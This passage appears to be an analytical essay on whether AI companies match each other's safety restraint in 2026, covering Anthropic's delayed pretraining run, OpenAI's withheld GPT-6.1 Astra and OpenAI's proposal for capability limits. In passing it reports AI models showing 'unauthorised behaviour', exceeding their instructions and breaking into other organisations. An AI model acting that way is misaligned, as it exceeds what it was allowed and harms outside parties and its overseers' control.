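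Competitors could more easily see OpenAI's decision of 28 September to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published seven weeks later, cites the model as an example of what the company holds back when it needs more time, and acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. Withholding a model means giving up sales, but a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so ordinary commercial caution could explain part of the decision.

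Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, the same day as that post, so OpenAI's decision hadn't persuaded Google to stop releasing models. But training for a large model usually begins months before its release, so this release can't show whether Google slowed any training in October.

### What Anthropic gave up on 30 November

In November, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. The delay is the year's best evidence of what a developer will give up by choice, because according to Amodei, no accident prompted it. He wrote that the company postponed the run because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time.

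Part of the delay may already have passed when competitors heard of it. A run postponed by exactly six weeks into January must originally have been due to start on 20 November or later, so up to ten days could have passed before the announcement. If the delay is longer, the original date could have been earlier.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that these people came from the teams that advance the frontier. Moving them probably slows capability research more than the summer's temporary transfer of product engineers did.

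According to Lotz, Amodei presented the 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successors as a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improving AI. Under the rule as described, Anthropic decides which models count. The rule doesn't slow the company down until another such model is ready, so on the day of the announcement it was still only a promise.

Rojas reports that Anthropic's current models remain available, so customers lost nothing they already had. The restraint will hurt the company later, if a competitor releases a better model first. In December, that harm is hard for rivals to measure, and probably for Anthropic too.

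Some of what the delay provided might also have appealed to a company with no interest in restraint. Anthropic used the time partly to protect its model weights from theft, and it built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei considered typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. The next model would be some of Anthropic's most valuable property, so strengthening security before training it serves shareholders as well as the public. The transfer of senior researchers to alignment is harder to explain by commercial interest.

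The delay may also have shortened Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks. Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, suggested that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn. OpenAI's two pauses with known dates total 25 days, about 60 per cent of Anthropic's delay, but that excludes the large run that stayed on hold and the research that had to wait for secure environments. Dearnaley also thought that Chinese companies were falling behind because American ones had made distillation (training a model on a competitor's outputs) much harder.

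If he is right, the most important influence of 2026 may have been OpenAI's influence on Anthropic. OpenAI's slower progress would have let Anthropic lose less ground by waiting. Anthropic would not have needed to trust OpenAI's motives, because a pause forced by an accident holds a company back as much as a voluntary one. However, Amodei gave other reasons for the delay, and the events are also consistent with Anthropic simply having become more worried about its own models.

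### OpenAI's essay, and the other companies

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* later the same day. They called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and proposed using perplexity together with other tests to set thresholds and measure progress towards those limits. Perplexity, which OpenAI calls the closest thing it has to a model's IQ, measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better.

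To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models, which becomes harder as they grow more capable. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its own future. It said every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment, but it announced no new delay.

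The proposal in OpenAI's essay builds on an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Amodei's announcement may have influenced when OpenAI published, but OpenAI can hardly have developed the whole proposal in reply that afternoon. OpenAI also complained that it didn't know whether rivals followed comparable standards, only hours after Anthropic had described its own at length. That passage was probably also written before Altman and Brockman had seen what Anthropic was doing.

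OpenAI gave up some secrecy by deciding to publish its perplexity figures over time, since competitors can use them to estimate how fast it is improving. This helps with the information problem and might make a later agreement easier, but it doesn't slow OpenAI down, so it doesn't count as matching Anthropic's delay.

Lotz's report, which Axios updated during the day, mentions no reply from Google, Meta or xAI. Any of them could have commented elsewhere or changed its plans without announcing it, so their reactions are unknown. Google released Gemini 4 Neon 12 days before Amodei's essay appeared, so the release is not evidence of Google's reaction.

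### Whether good practice spreads by competition

Amodei expects other companies to follow Anthropic's example for commercial reasons, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". His main evidence is what recruits tell the companies they turned down, and he adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it works through many uncoordinated decisions.

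In that passage Amodei doesn't name any of the practices or the companies that adopted them, so outsiders can't check the account. Even if it is accurate, Anthropic's competitors might have adopted the practices anyway, because recruits are likely to mention practices that AI researchers already admire, and competitors employ the same kind of researchers. A better test would compare how competitors' interest in a practice changed after recruits mentioned it with how their interest in equally popular but unmentioned practices changed over the same period.

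thezvi likes the recruiting effect but worries that it could mislead. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic know that they have to fit its culture, so they may cite a safety practice when they mostly care about something else. Competitors would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. That mistake would still encourage good practice for a while, but a competitor that discovered it might drop the practice again.

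The clearest public example in 2026 is OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. thezvi considers both promises excellent but says that the companies have not provided the full access they described. If so, OpenAI matched the promise before either company had fully kept it, as one would expect if competitors mainly want to look equally responsible to recruits. Recruits hear about a promise long before anyone can judge how well a company has kept it.

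A long delay also uses up the lead that gives Anthropic influence over its competitors, a difficulty Amodei partly acknowledges. He writes that a company can do more to raise others' standards when it is ahead, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. If competitors overtook Anthropic during the delay, recruits might still admire it, but its rivals would have less reason to copy it. thezvi objects more broadly that competitors copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices. He regards even Anthropic's standards as badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the added speed.

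### Publicity, politics or a delay needed anyway

Some people doubted Anthropic's sincerity long before November. When the company discussed a global slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he didn't think the call was genuine and that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The November delay is some evidence against his view, since Anthropic postponed a major run without being forced to by an accident.

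It isn't strong evidence, because the company was moving so fast. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that pace, even if Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. The actual delay stops much less than that, since other research continues.

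A second suspicion concerns politics. According to The AI Daily Brief, after the employee statement in July, critics complained of regulatory capture and virtue signalling, and said the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The delay partly answers the last complaint, because Anthropic did stop some of its own work. But Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also proposed legislation. Heather A. Cam, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, noticed that the six weeks would end close to when a new Congress was seated and feared a "fake out". A sincere company might choose the same moment, because it would also want legislators to listen.

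The risk involved weakens the publicity explanation. A commenter called Afterimage argued that Anthropic would be foolish to fake a pause in November, because it would lose what trust it has for a very minor gain. Afterimage expected a company to cheat, if at all, in the last few months before superintelligence, when the gain would be much larger. This makes an outright lie in November unlikely, but it also implies that an honest pause that month is poor evidence of what Anthropic would do when competitors most need to rely on it.

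The possibility that Anthropic needed the delay anyway is harder to dismiss. By its own account, its security and alignment were not yet good enough for the next generation of models, and improving them might take all six weeks. Competitors would learn more if Anthropic said in January that its safeguards were ready and still waited longer for some other reason, such as giving outsiders time to check them.

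### What would count as a response in kind

A rival would be responding in kind if it heard of Anthropic's delay and then accepted a comparable delay that it would not otherwise have made. For example, Google might announce in December that it had moved a large training run from February to April, and show an outside evaluator the original schedule. Matching the 14-day wait would be easier, because a rival could promise it immediately and would not have to delay anything until its next model was ready. An essay about caution would not count as a response in kind, but a late product might if outsiders could rule out ordinary reasons for the delay.

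Even a well-documented delay would be hard to attribute to a competitor's restraint, because the leading companies had similar accidents in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations. Google's disclosure, about attacks in May, came in September after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU. If several companies then slowed down, each might be responding to its own accidents, which would look the same as imitation.

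Government pressure could have a similar effect. Lotz reported at the end of November that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that expected tighter rules might slow down early to comply with them or to gain more influence over their content. A developer short of chips might also postpone a training run to serve paying customers, then describe the postponement as caution.

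Delays have so many other causes that a few days of observation provide very little evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks Google is equally likely to be responsive or unresponsive to other companies' restraint. Suppose also that a responsive Google would have a 40 per cent chance of announcing a delay within six weeks, while an unresponsive one would have a 20 per cent chance of doing so for ordinary reasons. If Google did announce a delay within that time, the observer's estimate of the probability that it was responsive should rise from 50 to 67 per cent.

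If announcements were equally likely on any day, three days without one should lower the estimate from 50 to 49.6 per cent. The whole six weeks without one, until about when Anthropic may begin its run, should lower it only to 43 per cent.
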